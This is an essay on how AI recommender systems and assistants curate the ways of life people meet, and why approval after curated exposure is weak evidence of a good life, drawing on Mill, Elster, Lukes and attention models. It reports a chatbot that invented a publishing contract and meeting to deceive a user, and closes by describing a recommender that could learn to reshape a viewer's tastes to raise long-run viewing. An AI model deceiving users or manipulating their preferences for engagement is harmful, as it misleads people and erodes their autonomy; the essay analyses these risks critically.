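# AI control over which ways of life people encounter

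## Why approval after exposure is taken as evidence of a good life

People's approval of their own lives is ordinary evidence about whether those lives are good. Pollsters rely on it when they ask about life satisfaction, and so do people who ask a friend whether moving to the country was a mistake. The evidence seems stronger when the person has seen other ways of life. A monk who once ran a business and prefers the monastery gives better evidence about monastic life than one who entered at twelve and has rarely left.

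A way of life is a lasting pattern of work, relationships, place and belief that a person could adopt, such as joining a religious order or raising a large family. Endorsement is a person's considered approval of the way of life they lead. Exposure means having met an alternative, whether by hearing it mentioned or by staying a long time among people who live it. Nobody meets every alternative, so each person chooses from a menu, the small set of available lives that they have met. A curator is any person, institution or system that selects the menu and how it is presented, intentionally or not. Families, villages and churches have always been curators, and newspapers and broadcasters became curators later. AI systems now do a growing share of the curating, through recommender systems that rank posts and videos and through assistants and companions that people consult about their plans.

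### A future that approves of itself

A century from now, nearly everyone in a society might say, when asked in private and given time to think, that they are glad to live as they do. This might not show that the society has succeeded, because it also raised these people, taught them what to admire and settled what they would hear about other ways of living. They would approve of good lives, but they might approve just as warmly of mediocre ones if the society had kept them from noticing. This is a self-endorsing future, one whose inhabitants approve of it perhaps because it shaped their approval.

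In *Better Futures*, William MacAskill (2025) argues that a future could be wonderful by present standards and still fall far short of what is possible. People picturing utopia tend to describe their own society without its worst flaws and with plenty of what they already want. MacAskill thinks the step from today's world to that "common-sense utopia" might be very small compared with the step from there to the best futures humanity could reach. This suggests a problem for surveys, because residents of the common-sense utopia would sincerely approve of it, and nothing in their experience would give them cause to complain.

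MacAskill thinks society should aim for viatopia, a condition in which it can steer itself towards near-best outcomes, with many moral views flourishing and many futures still open. MacAskill offers no blueprint for the better future and thinks committing to one now would be a great mistake. Without a blueprint, society needs some other guide, and its members' judgements about the lives they have tried are an obvious candidate. If those judgements are unreliable, a society guided by them cannot reliably steer towards near-best outcomes.

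Every upbringing shapes people, so the complaint against a society cannot be only that it shapes its members. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how interaction with AI changes what people want, cites Aristotle's view that moral education should form desire through habit, and lists fairness and tolerance among the values that institutions still cultivate on purpose. The complaint must be about some narrower kind of shaping, which is easier to see in one life than in a whole civilisation.

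Ana lives in a leisure town, where machines do nearly all the work and residents fill their days with sport, games and long meals. She could leave and join a farming commune, a religious order or a travelling theatre, and all three would take her. An AI system chooses which clips of them she sees, whose testimony she hears, how often, and what appears alongside. After a year, Ana reports that she has looked at the alternatives and likes her town best. How strongly does her report support the claim that life in the town is good for her?

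### Mill's competent judges

The classic reason for giving weight to a report like Ana's comes from *Utilitarianism*, by the nineteenth-century English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill held that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and he proposed comparing two pleasures by the preferences of people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, apart from any feeling that they ought to, it is the more desirable. If they prefer it even though it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other, it is superior in quality. Where the judges disagree, the majority decides.

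Mill applies the test to whole "modes of existence" as well as to single pleasures, setting aside their moral attributes and consequences. In his view, no one can judge between two alternatives better than people who have experienced both. Even learning which of two pains is sharper requires asking someone who has felt both. He reasons the same way about Socrates and the fool. The fool may think his own lot is better, but Socrates is the better judge because only he has seen both sides of the question.

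Ana is a weak witness by this standard so far, because Mill asks for experience and she has only watched clips. A winter on the farm would help, but it might not be enough, since Mill also requires judges to be equally capable of enjoying both of the things they compare. He uses this condition to answer the objection that many people start out with noble enthusiasms and sink into indolence as they age. Mill replies that these people never really chose the lower pleasures over the higher. In his view, their work and company had weakened their capacity for the higher pleasures, and they took up the lower ones because they either had access to nothing else or could no longer enjoy anything else.

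Mill's reply shows he knew that circumstances could make someone a poor judge. Ten years of ease might leave Ana unable to enjoy hard work or prayer, and then she would learn little from even a long visit. But the reply also lets people dismiss any verdict they dislike, by claiming that whoever prefers the lower pleasure must have lost the ability to enjoy the higher one. Without an independent way to check that ability, the test could end up accepting only judges who agree with Mill.

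Judges need ways of life to compare, and the third chapter of Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) explains where these might come from. Mill calls for "experiments of living" (later writers usually say "experiments in living"). He argues that people should be free to try different modes of life at their own risk, so that the worth of each can show itself in practice. The chapter also contains an early sketch of the self-endorsing society. Mill observes that the majority are satisfied with the ways of mankind because they made those ways, and they cannot see why the same ways should not suit everybody. These people choose only among things commonly done.

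Other people's experience also cannot simply replace one's own. Mill accepts custom as presumptive evidence of what has worked, but discounts it because the experience behind it may be too narrow, people may have misread it, or the experience, even correctly read, may not suit the person now deciding. The same doubts apply to a commune member's glowing testimony on Ana's screen. Mill remarks that a life is harder to fit than a coat, and that even a coat will not fit a man unless a tailor makes it to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from.

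Mill never says who decides which ways of life people encounter. *Utilitarianism* doesn't explain how its judges came by their experience. In *On Liberty*, the alternatives come from eccentrics and innovators living in view of their neighbours. Following the Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt, Mill held that human development needs both freedom and a "variety of situations", and he worried that this variety was shrinking in England because people increasingly read, heard and saw the same things. He blamed custom and mass opinion, which affect everyone at once and which no one aims at a particular person. Ana's case differs because her society may contain as many communes and religious orders as ever, yet her view of them can still be narrow, or slanted in a way that her neighbour's is not.

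### Elster's sour grapes

Approval can mislead even without a curator. In the fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes*, used the story to raise a difficulty for utilitarianism, which judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that measure, the fox loses nothing if he is kept from the grapes, since he does not want them. Yet he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he could not have them. Elster calls a want formed in this way an adaptive preference, meaning one that has narrowed to fit the options a person believes they have. Robeyns, in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, describes a broader idea of adaptation, in which people feel better about their lives than their objective circumstances warrant.

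Elster separates adaptation from learning. A farm labourer who dreads the city may come to prefer it after moving there. If he has learned what city life is like, the new preference should survive a move back to the farm, but if he has merely got used to the city, moving back will probably reverse it. Like Mill, Elster would give more weight to the preferences of someone who knows both ways of life, and he considers a policy of letting people sample lives without committing to them. The drawback he sees is that people raised in the countryside every second year would choose with better information but would have "less substance as persons".

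More exposure can also make people less content. Elster supposes that before the Industrial Revolution people thought their way of life was the best available. In his example, they later preferred industrial society but wanted more of its benefits so badly that their total satisfaction fell. The change was a loss if measured by satisfaction alone, though they would not have voted to go back. Elster does not treat the earlier contentment as decisive, because contentment born of resignation may measure the same as any other kind. He concludes that "ethics needs history", meaning that one has to ask how people came to want what they want.

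Elster's main suggestion for how an outsider could detect adaptation is to check whether the person is free to do otherwise. If Ana wants to stay in the leisure town and knows she is free to stay or leave, then necessity did not produce her wish. A second, more tentative test is how rankings change when the options change. A preference may become indifference, or indifference may become a preference, but a preference between two options should not reverse. For example, a fox who likes raspberries better than strawberries should not come to like strawberries better because he has given up on grapes. If Ana ranked the theatre above the religious order, and reversed the two merely because the commune stopped taking newcomers, her rankings would be suspect.

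Ana can pass both checks and still have a curated view. She knows the commune would take her, and her rankings are stable, but she has seen its members mostly in the rain. Elster concedes that the freedom test excludes only adaptation, and that other "disreputable psychic mechanisms" could still have shaped the want. He treats deliberate manipulation separately, because adaptation starts inside the person, who finds frustration hard to bear. He condemns manipulation outright but, following the historian Paul Veyne's work on classical antiquity, doubts that rulers can instil contentment deliberately. That doubt is probably more justified for Roman magistrates than for software that can try many presentations on many people and keep whichever ones leave them satisfied.

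In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Ben Colburn (2011) criticizes Elster for listing processes that damage autonomy without ever giving a positive account of it. Colburn argues that adaptation works by covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what truly explains their preference. A fox who admitted why he despised the grapes would find it hard to keep despising them. Curation fits this description only in part, because the system's operator could tell Ana exactly how the system picks her clips, and she might or might not still approve.

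### What selection does to the numbers

Suppose 200 people have all had some exposure to alternative ways of life. Half have lives that are good for them, and half have lives that are bad for them. If 95% of the first group and 30% of the second endorse their lives, then 125 people do so, and 95 of them have good lives. An observer who initially gave a person a 50% chance of having a good life should raise that to 76% on learning that the person endorses it.

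Now suppose a curator chooses what the people in bad lives see, so that 90% of them endorse. Of the 185 endorsements, 95 come from good lives, so an endorsement raises the observer's estimate that a life is good from 50% to only 51%, even though nobody in a good life has changed their answer. In general, the odds that a life is good after an endorsement equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the chance of endorsement if the life is good, divided by the chance if it is bad. The curator has cut the ratio of those two chances from about 3.2 to about 1.06.

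| What happens to people in bad lives | Share of them who endorse | Chance the life is good, given endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exposure | 30% | 76% |
| A curator wins their approval | 90% | 51% |
| Even chance of either of the above | 60% | 61% |
| A curator helps them see what is wrong | 10% | 90% |

These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get, but the pattern does not depend on them. In the second row, the observer's view barely changes, so the endorsement is almost no evidence either way about whether the life is good. The third row shows that even a suspicion of curation weakens the evidence. The fourth shows that selection can also strengthen it, as when a good careers adviser chooses the options.

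Refusals keep somewhat more of their value as evidence. With ordinary exposure, 5 people in good lives and 70 in bad ones withhold approval, so a refusal lowers the probability that a life is good to about 7%. Under the curator, the numbers are 5 and 10, and a refusal still lowers the probability to 33%.

Mill's majority rule does not make approval under the curator strong evidence. Ten independent endorsements of the same life would raise the odds in its favour to about 100,000 to 1 under ordinary exposure, but only to about 1.7 to 1, or 63%, under the curator. Even 63% is too high if one system chose what all ten people saw, because their verdicts are then not independent.

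### The argument in premises

The worry about AI and approval can now take a more exact form:

1. Endorsement is evidence that a life is good only if endorsement would be less likely were the life bad.
2. Exposure to alternatives is supposed to secure this, because people in bad lives who see better ones tend to stop approving.
3. A curator can undo it, by choosing which alternatives people see and how those alternatives look.
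4. AI systems are increasingly the curators.
5. So endorsement after curated exposure may show little about whether the life is good.

The first premise follows from what evidence is. Mill and Elster both accept the second, though Elster's labourer shows that a preference can change without becoming better informed. The third and fourth are empirical, and the strength of the conclusion depends on them. For example, a curator who could raise approval of bad lives only from 30% to 35% would do little harm.

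*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) similarly argues that where an AI system can change how salient, intense or feasible people's preferences seem to them, what they buy or spend time on is not independent evidence of their welfare. It calls for reflective endorsement as one of several safeguards. The argument above suggests that this safeguard may not be enough, because however long Ana reflects, she will still be reflecting on what the system showed her.

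The argument gives Ana's approval less weight, but it doesn't give anyone else's opinion of her life more weight or license others to overrule her. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, asks when a system may resist a user's stated preferences for her longer-term good, and who has the standing to define that good. Nothing in the argument about Ana gives the AI system or its owner that standing.

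The premises assume that a life can be good or bad for Ana whether or not she endorses it, but some philosophers think endorsement is part or all of what makes a life good, rather than evidence that it is good. Doubts about objective value are less of an obstacle. MacAskill suggests that anyone who rejects objective moral facts can take "the correct view" to mean the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection. The question is then whether Ana's approval now matches the approval she would give after such a process, and a slanted view of the commune could still make them differ.

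## Available, encountered and considered ways of life

Ana could have a slanted view of the commune, but she could also have no view of it at all, because a way of life can be open to her without ever entering her thoughts. It helps to distinguish three sets of options. The first contains every way of life she could take up, given her money, her health and the willingness of other people to have her. The second is her menu, which contains the ones she has encountered. The third contains only those she weighs by asking herself whether she would rather live that way. Marketing researchers call this third set the consideration set, a term they coined for the few brands a shopper actually compares. Each set normally lies inside the one before it.

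The travelling theatre can drop out at either step. The system that picks Ana's clips might never show it to her, so she doesn't know to ask to join, even though the theatre would take her. Or the system might show it once, between a recipe and a football match, and Ana might enjoy the juggling without wondering about joining. In both cases theatre life remains formally open to her, but her staying in the town is no evidence of how the town compares with the theatre, because she never compared them.

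An observer sees only that Ana stayed, so both cases look the same as a third, in which she thought hard about the theatre and turned it down.

### Working out what someone considered

The standard economic theory of revealed preference cannot distinguish these cases. It holds that a person prefers x to y if she picks x when y is available, which assumes that she considered y. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, drop that assumption. In one of their examples, a person reads only the first page of search results and picks the best item on it, but the item she would have liked most is on the second page. *Limited attention and models of choice* (2025) describes this as a selection bias.

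In the model, the person has a stable ranking of all the options and picks the highest-ranked of those she considers. An observer sees her choices but neither her ranking nor her consideration set. Without a further assumption, the observer can conclude nothing, because she may have ignored every option except the one she chose. Masatlioglu and colleagues therefore assume that removing an option she is not considering leaves her consideration set unchanged. Formally, Γ(S) = Γ(S without x) whenever x is not in Γ(S), where Γ(S) is the set she considers when the options in S are available. They call a pattern of attention that meets this condition an attention filter. Someone who has never heard of x meets it, since she cannot notice that x has gone. Someone who considers only the three cheapest suppliers also meets it, because removing a more expensive supplier does not change which three are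 cheapest.

Under this condition, if a person picks x but picks something else once y is removed, then she had considered y and prefers x to y.

Suppose the town, the commune and the religious order are all open to Ana, and she picks the town. Then the order stops taking newcomers, and she picks the commune. If she had not been considering the order, its closing would have left her consideration set unchanged, and she would have picked the town again. So she had considered the order, and since she picked the town over it, she prefers the town.

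The rule does not establish how Ana ranks the town and the commune, which seems odd at first because she switched from one to the other. She may like the commune best and have overlooked it until the order dropped out, or she may like the town best and have stopped considering it afterwards. The second explanation is hard to believe of someone who lives in the town. An observer who rules it out can infer that Ana considered both the town and the commune once the order was gone, so she prefers the commune and must have overlooked it the first time. Her original choice of the town was sincere, but she made it while a life she likes better was open to her. Masatlioglu and colleagues allow for such outside knowledge and suggest getting it from eye-tracking and the tracking systems of online shops.

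Had Ana stayed in the town when the order closed, an observer could have inferred nothing about the order from her two choices. She might have considered and rejected it, or never thought about it. Her choices from other menus could sometimes show which, but only if removing an option changes her choice somewhere. If her choices never reverse in this way, an observer using the model can't learn anything about her preferences or her attention. She may be weighing every option and preferring the town, or she may look only at whatever she ends up choosing. Unwavering loyalty to a way of life is therefore the least informative pattern in this model, although most people would take it as the best evidence in favour of that way of life. An observer who assumed that Ana always considers at least two options could recover her whole ranking, but would be assuming a good part of what they wanted to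 find out.

A curator can even make people's choices suggest the opposite of what they prefer. Masatlioglu and colleagues imagine a supermarket with two aisles and a customer who walks down only the first. The shop puts product y in the first aisle whenever it has any, and product x is too bulky to share an aisle with y. The customer prefers x, but whenever y is in stock, x is in the second aisle, so she never picks it. When x and y are the only two products, she picks y. A planner who judged her welfare by these choices would conclude that y is better for her, and a cautious welfare criterion that the economists Bernheim and Rangel had proposed gives the same result.

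The attention rule recovers her true preference from how her choices change as products sell out. With all four products in stock, she picks a third one, z. When y runs out, x moves into the first aisle and she picks x, so she prefers z to y. When z runs out too, she switches to the fourth product, so she prefers x to z. She therefore prefers x to y.

A feed could violate the condition that these inferences depend on. Suppose Ana scrolls past every clip of the order without a thought. The order closes, the system replaces its clips with clips of the commune, and she notices one of them. She switches to the commune, and the rule wrongly implies that she had considered the order. The supermarket avoids this problem only because the customer looks at everything in the first aisle. Anyone who wants to infer Ana's preferences from her choices therefore has to know how her curator responds when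 an option disappears.

### An adviser that misreads the menu

People increasingly ask an AI system for a recommendation instead of looking through the options themselves. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models an adviser that interprets the menu of options and then picks the one it ranks highest. Like a person with limited attention, the adviser may leave options out, but it may also include options that aren't on the menu. In the paper's example, someone asks for the most interesting paper on political polarisation from the economics literature and gets one from the *Annual Review of Political Science*. The three sets then no longer nest, because a person may consider ways of life that aren't available to them. Ana could consider a commune that would never take her, or one that doesn't exist.

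Kops and Tsakas need an assumption too. They assume monotonicity, which means that enlarging the menu never removes anything from the adviser's interpretation of it. For example, if the adviser counts a paper as economics, it also counts that paper as social science. This gives a different rule. When the adviser recommends y from a small menu and x from a larger menu that contains the small one, it ranks x above y, because y must also have been in its interpretation of the larger menu.

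Suppose the adviser makes Ana's two choices for her, picking the town from all three options and the commune when the order is no longer available. Monotonicity then implies that the adviser ranks the town above the commune, but nothing follows about the order. Under the attention filter, the same choices implied that the town ranks above the order, with no conclusion about the commune. Two assumptions that both sound harmless therefore lead from the same observations to conclusions that do not overlap. If we also assume that Ana always considers her own town, the attention filter model ranks the commune above the town, the opposite of the adviser's ranking.

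Which assumption is better depends on the machine. Under monotonicity, an adviser that never adds options can never drop any either. Such an adviser has to read a menu of one correctly, and monotonicity then carries that option into its reading of every larger menu. In Ana's case, the adviser ranks the town above the commune but recommended the commune from the pair, so it must have dropped the town. Monotonicity then implies that it would recommend somewhere else if Ana asked about the town alone, which would be a bizarre fault in an assistant that only shortens its lists. An assistant that always considers its top three options breaks monotonicity, since a fourth option can push out one of the three, but it satisfies the attention filter. The model of Kops and Tsakas fits a different failure, where the system has misunderstood what the user is asking for.

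They also show that several rankings can usually explain the same recommendations. Every recommendation could suit Ana even if the adviser's ranking differs from hers, so a record of good recommendations is weaker evidence of a shared outlook than it seems.

### Keeping options off the table

Political scientists had a version of this argument in the 1960s. Robert Dahl studied power in New Haven by looking at whose preferences prevailed in open disagreements. Different groups won on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, objected that looking only at decisions misses issues that never come up for one. They described "nondecision-making", the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues by shaping a community's values, myths and procedures. Someone who studied Ana in Dahl's way would find that she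 got what she picked every time, and would never come across the theatre.

Bachrach and Baratz define power more strictly than most. In their account, one party has power over another only if the two are in conflict and the second gives way for fear of a penalty. Nobody threatens Ana, so the system that picks her clips has no power over her in this sense, though it may influence her, or manipulate her if its aim is hidden from her. Bachrach and Baratz also warn against inferring power from agreement. A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass can hardly cite their passage as proof of power over Congress. Similarly, if Ana accepts nearly everything the system offers, the system may have learned to offer what she already likes.

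Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, complained that the idea of a nondecision fails to distinguish covert control from the general bias of a community's institutions and values. The theatre might be missing from Ana's screen because the town's owners hid it, or because its clips are shaky and nobody watches them. Ana learns nothing about the theatre in either case, but the reason it is missing matters for blame and is also evidence about whether she would have chosen that life. Shaky camerawork is a poor guide to whether she would enjoy it. Owners who want to keep her, however, have a reason to hide the alternatives most likely to tempt her, so a deliberately hidden option is, other things equal, more likely to be one she would have taken.

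The sociologist Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Bachrach and Baratz still looked for people with grievances, even if those grievances never reached the agenda. Lukes argued that the most effective power stops grievances from forming by shaping what people want. On this view, Ana could encounter all four ways of life, weigh each carefully, and still prefer the town because living there had shaped what she wanted. Examining the three sets would not reveal that influence.

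Critics asked who decides what a person's real interests are. If Ana wants the life she has, a theorist who says it is against her interests seems to be replacing her values with his own. Lukes replied that the person herself decides, when she can choose relatively independently of the power in question. He thought there was sometimes evidence of such choices, because power sometimes weakens. For instance, many members of India's lowest castes took opportunities to leave the caste system by converting to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which they would not have done if they had truly accepted their place in it.

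The reply is good because it lets Ana decide and her answer could prove the theorist wrong, but it is hard to apply. Ana would have to spend time away from the system that picks her clips, and some other curator would then choose what she sees. If she changed her mind, the cause might be the new influence rather than the absence of the old one. In the book's second edition, Lukes conceded that people have many interests, which often conflict. Even without the system, Ana might want both the commune for its company and the town for its comforts, and there may be no fact about her real interests that decides between them.

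### Opting, converting and drifting

Both economic models assume a single ranking that stays fixed as options are added or removed. But some choices change the ranking. If Ana joins the religious order, she will probably come to care about things that bore her now, and in ten years she will judge both the order and the town by different standards.

Ullmann-Margalit (1985), in *Opting*, calls big decisions of this sort "opting". An opting decision is likely to transform the person's core beliefs and values, and it is irrevocable, or so hard to reverse that it might as well be. The person believes that she has a genuine choice between at least two viable alternatives and that the choice will change her permanently. The rejected alternative also keeps a "shadow presence" in her life, because she may later judge how well her choice turned out by comparing it with the one she rejected. Ullmann-Margalit's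 examples, which she offers tentatively, include Edward VIII giving up the throne for the woman he loved.

A person who doesn't believe she has a choice is converting. She knows her life is about to change but feels compelled, and afterwards she typically regards her old life as wrong or wicked. She is drifting if she doesn't believe the decision is big. She makes one small decision after another and sees only in retrospect that together they determined the course of her life. People enter careers, marriages and sometimes crime this way. An onlooker may be unable to tell an opter from a convert, because they differ in how they saw the situation. Three equally contented members of Ana's religious order might have arrived by the three different routes, and no one could tell from their contentment alone which route each had taken.

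Opting raises a difficulty for endorsement even when nobody is steering the person's choice. In *Big Decisions* (2006), a later version of the essay, Ullmann-Margalit mentions a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring once they had them. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. "Who is asking?" she writes. "Who is answering, and on whose behalf?" By Mill's standard the man is now the better judge because he has lived both lives. But he judges with tastes he acquired by becoming a father, and his earlier self had correctly predicted the outcome and disliked it.

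Ullmann-Margalit infers that the usual idea of rational choice does not cover opting, since nobody can choose by standards she does not yet have and cannot foresee. Chang disputes this in *Transformative Choices*, arguing that standard theories of choice face no special difficulty when an event after the choice transforms the person, as in Ullmann-Margalit's cases. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, accepts that people often make their biggest decisions with little reasoning but denies that they have to. People who gave up communism or life on a kibbutz usually started from results they disliked and reasoned back to doubts about its first principles. If Ben-Menahem is right, a person's approval of her way of life can retain some value as evidence even after that life has transformed her, provided she can still see how it is turning out.

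### The illusion of opting

AI enters this literature with Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*. The illusion, as Ji defines it, is the deceptive appearance of a meaningful choice about one's life while the ability to make such a choice is weakening. The person seems to opt but has really converted or drifted. (Ji treats conversion as a kind of coercion, whereas Ullmann-Margalit means a compulsion that the convert feels, which may come from no one.)

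Ji's opening case is a security guard in Guangdong who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot became one of the few conversation partners who would answer him at length. Over several months it went from praising his poems to describing a 100,000-yuan publishing contract with a 30% share of royalties, and finally named a place in his town where he was to meet an agent and sign. He prepared carefully and went, but the chatbot had made up both the appointment and the contract. He printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took a train to the chatbot company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

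The chatbot added an option to this man's menu without removing any, much as the adviser in *Choice via AI* can recommend something that isn't available. He had few other people to ask. Ji says more generally that a well-supported person can treat an AI recommendation as one input among many, while for someone with few trusted guides it may become the main way they picture their future. Still, the guard's case is plainly one of deception, and a critic could say it needs no newer term.

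The second case has the opposite weakness. A student chooses computer science when AI seems to make the training valuable, and within a few years AI has reorganised entry-level coding work and made junior jobs harder to get. Nobody lied to the student or hid anything. If this is an illusion of opting, then perhaps any apprenticeship in a trade that a new machine later destroys is one too, and the term starts to cover ordinary bad luck. Ji's complaint is stronger when a system presents an unsettled future as settled, for example by giving a student a percentage chance of success in a career without mentioning that the career or the student may soon change beyond recognition.

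Ji holds that the illusion "can arise amid abundant options". Neither case tests this cleanly as it stands, but Ana's can if we suppose that the town, the commune, the order and the theatre are all open to her and that the system shows her all four fairly. She could still convert. If one of them comes to feel inevitable, she will be able to list the other three but won't believe that any of them is a real possibility for her. Her consideration set will have shrunk to one, while her menu still has all four options. So conversion does involve a loss, but only at the last of the three steps, consideration.

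A person can drift into a way of life even if she regularly considers the alternatives. Suppose an assistant asks Ana each month whether she would like to stay in the town for another month, and describes the alternatives honestly. She weighs them and sensibly stays, because a month is short and moving is a nuisance. Fifteen years later, her friends, skills and tastes all belong to the town, and the commune she could have joined wants younger people. If someone asks how she came to live there, she says that she chose it, and she did choose to stay 180 times, but each time only for another month.

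Ullmann-Margalit recommends small steps as a reasonable way to handle a decision too big to face at once. For example, someone might live with a partner before marrying, or teach for a term in a country before moving there. This works because the person keeps the big decision in mind throughout and can reverse each step. Ana had neither advantage, because the assistant never raised the larger question and each month made leaving a little harder.

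A defender of the three sets could answer that one option was missing, because the assistant offered Ana another month in the town but never a life there to accept or refuse. That is fair, but it places the fault in how the assistant described the choice rather than in which ways of life she saw. An auditor who checked her options in any month before the commune closed to her would have found all four ways of life.

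## How feeds decide which lives appear

To learn why Ana saw clips of four ways of life and not forty, an auditor would have to look at how the system picks clips. Most large recommender systems use the same three stages, described in *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training such systems. Candidate generation, also called retrieval, fetches a small set of possibly relevant items out of billions. Ranking scores that set, usually by predicted clicks or viewing time. Re-ranking then adjusts the order for aims such as variety, fairness and revenue. The system records how people respond to the items they see, and engineers train the next version on that record.

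### From billions of videos to twenty

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users selects videos for each of them. The system first cuts billions of videos to several million candidates. For each user it keeps an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises her tastes based on her past viewing. It uses this to predict how long she would watch each candidate and whether she would like or share it. It then scores each video by a weighted sum of these predictions, with weights that follow the platform's business goals, and sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to her phone. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day and watches 120 of them for five seconds or more.

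A way of life can drop out of the feed at any step, but it leaves the least trace when it drops out at retrieval. If the farming commune's videos never enter the candidate set, the system computes no score for them, and Ana's record shows no rejection. Retrieval mostly fetches items that resemble what she or similar people have watched, so if she watches football and cookery, she gets more of both. The commune can be left out without anyone at the platform having an opinion about communes. The religious order might drop out even before retrieval, because if it bans phones, it uploads nothing.

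When a feed ranks posts, the weight it gives each kind of response affects which version of the commune Ana sees. X has published code for its "For You" feed, and JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of that code, reports that the model predicts the probability of about sixty possible responses to each post and multiplies each probability by a weight. A like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply has a weight of 5. Suppose Ana has a 10% chance of liking a quiet film of the commune's harvest and a 0.2% chance of replying to it, while an angry thread about whether communes are cults has a 2% chance of each. Counting only likes and replies, the film scores 0.06 and the thread 0.11, so the thread ranks higher even though she is five times as likely to like the film.

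Re-ranking often helps unfamiliar material. In X's code, according to JOPR, a second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score, and a later step penalises posts that are too similar to one another. But re-ranking only reorders the posts that retrieval selected, so it cannot add posts about a commune if retrieval left them out.

Some companies are now merging the stages. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina and Ulianova, 2026) reports that a single model at Yandex Music replaced more than 15 candidate generators and the rankers behind them. In *TGR* (2026), Tencent aims to do the same for part of its system. An auditor trying to find where such a model dropped the commune will probably have fewer intermediate lists to inspect. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) goes further by combining recommendation with the generation of personalised videos, so a future feed might show Ana a generated video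 of a commune that nobody has filmed.

### Twenty showings without a response

A feed that learns from responses can permanently stop showing a way of life because its first few viewers happened not to respond. Suppose clips of a familiar life, such as coaching sport in the leisure town, have interested 10% of viewers over many thousands of showings. The platform then adds clips of the travelling theatre, which would interest 12%. The chance that none of the first 20 viewers responds to the theatre is 0.88 to the power 20, or about 8%. If that happens, a system that ranks only by observed response rates the theatre at 0% and never shows it again, so the rating is never corrected.

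Even 8% understates the risk, because one response in 20 is a rate of 5%, which is also below 10%. A system that compared the two lives after 20 showings would therefore drop the better one about 29% of the time. Mistakes in the other direction tend to correct themselves. If the first 20 viewers happen to love a dull clip, the system keeps showing it and its rating falls to its true level. The errors that last are therefore mostly against unfamiliar lives.

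*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls this a closed feedback loop, in which people give feedback only on what they see and the system trains on that feedback. Unlike the system in the example, real systems also predict a new clip's appeal from its resemblance to older clips. This helps the theatre if circus clips did well, but hurts it if viewers disliked clips from an earlier, worse theatre company.

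The usual remedy is exploration, which means showing items whose appeal is uncertain to learn about them. A platform can reserve some slots for new or little-seen videos. It can also replace each predicted score with a random draw from the range of scores consistent with the evidence, so that an item with a short record sometimes ranks high. If every newcomer got 1,000 showings before any comparison, the chance of the theatre looking worse than coaching would fall from 29% to about 2%. A hundred showings would lower it only to 23%, because 12% and 10% are close together.

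The platform loses responses whenever a newcomer turns out worse than the familiar clips. If a typical newcomer interests 4% of viewers, showing it 1,000 times gets 60 fewer responses than the familiar clips would. The theatre gains 20 responses per 1,000 showings, so it takes 3,000 showings of the theatre to make up for each failure. A platform that serves billions of videos a day can absorb these losses, but it cannot run the same test on Ana alone. At 400 videos a day, 1,000 theatre clips would fill her feed for two and a half days. Systems therefore test newcomers on many people and infer what each person would like, which works badly for someone whose tastes resemble nobody else's.

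Su and colleagues tested exploration on one of the largest short-video platforms. One group of users got a feed with slots reserved for new and little-seen videos, and a separate group got the ordinary feed. Videos lost their reserved slots once they had enough positive responses. Exploration increased the number of videos that then got more than 100 positive responses within a week by 119%, and the number that got more than ten million within three months by 54%. In another test, which used random draws instead of reserved slots, users responded positively to 1.25% more distinct topics, a real but small gain if the aim is to acquaint people with many new ways of life.

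Showing items of uncertain appeal often reduces engagement at first, and ordinary tests miss much of the later benefit because treated and untreated users share one pool of videos. A team whose bonus depends on this quarter's viewing time therefore has a reason to explore too little. But exploration doesn't always cause a short-term loss. *PIE* (2023) describes a live test in which one group saw exploratory videos while the system did not use their responses, and a measure of connections between users and creators still rose by 0.55%. On X, according to JOPR, the current exploration step can lift one little-seen post to around fifteenth place in a feed of 35.

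In 2022, the Chinese platform accidentally tested the effect of exploration when it spent a week boosting short videos in which celebrities told people to go to sleep. The boost applied to a random tenth of users, only between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., and stopped for each user after one reminder had appeared. That group's usage in those hours rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Luo and colleagues think the system had shown some people too little celebrity material to detect that they liked it. On their account, the reminders provided that evidence, and the feed adjusted.

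As feeds shifted towards games, anime and sport, other subjects appeared less often. In relative terms, the share of rural and farming videos fell by 1.2% during the campaign and 1.5% over the following eight weeks, and the share of book videos fell by 2.4%. Farming videos made up 3.25% of the feed, or about 13 of 400 videos a day, so the average loss was roughly one farming video every five days. Only 18% of the boosted group saw a reminder, so the loss for those people may have been several times larger. Ana would hardly notice the change, but a bedtime campaign had made farming life slightly rarer in feeds for weeks without anyone deciding that it should.

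### When changing the viewer pays

The examples so far treat tastes as fixed, with the system trying to discover them. But a system can also improve the match between a person and her feed by changing her tastes.

Suppose Ana has mixed tastes and watches for 60 minutes a day. If she came to care only about sport, she would watch for 90, because the platform has endless sport. To change her tastes, the system would have to show her more sport than she wants for a month, during which she would watch for only 50 minutes a day. This would lower the reward of a system rewarded for each day's viewing, but a system rewarded for viewing over a year would lose 300 minutes in the first month and gain about 10,000 in the rest of the year. The second system could arrive at this strategy by trial and error without any engineer intending it.

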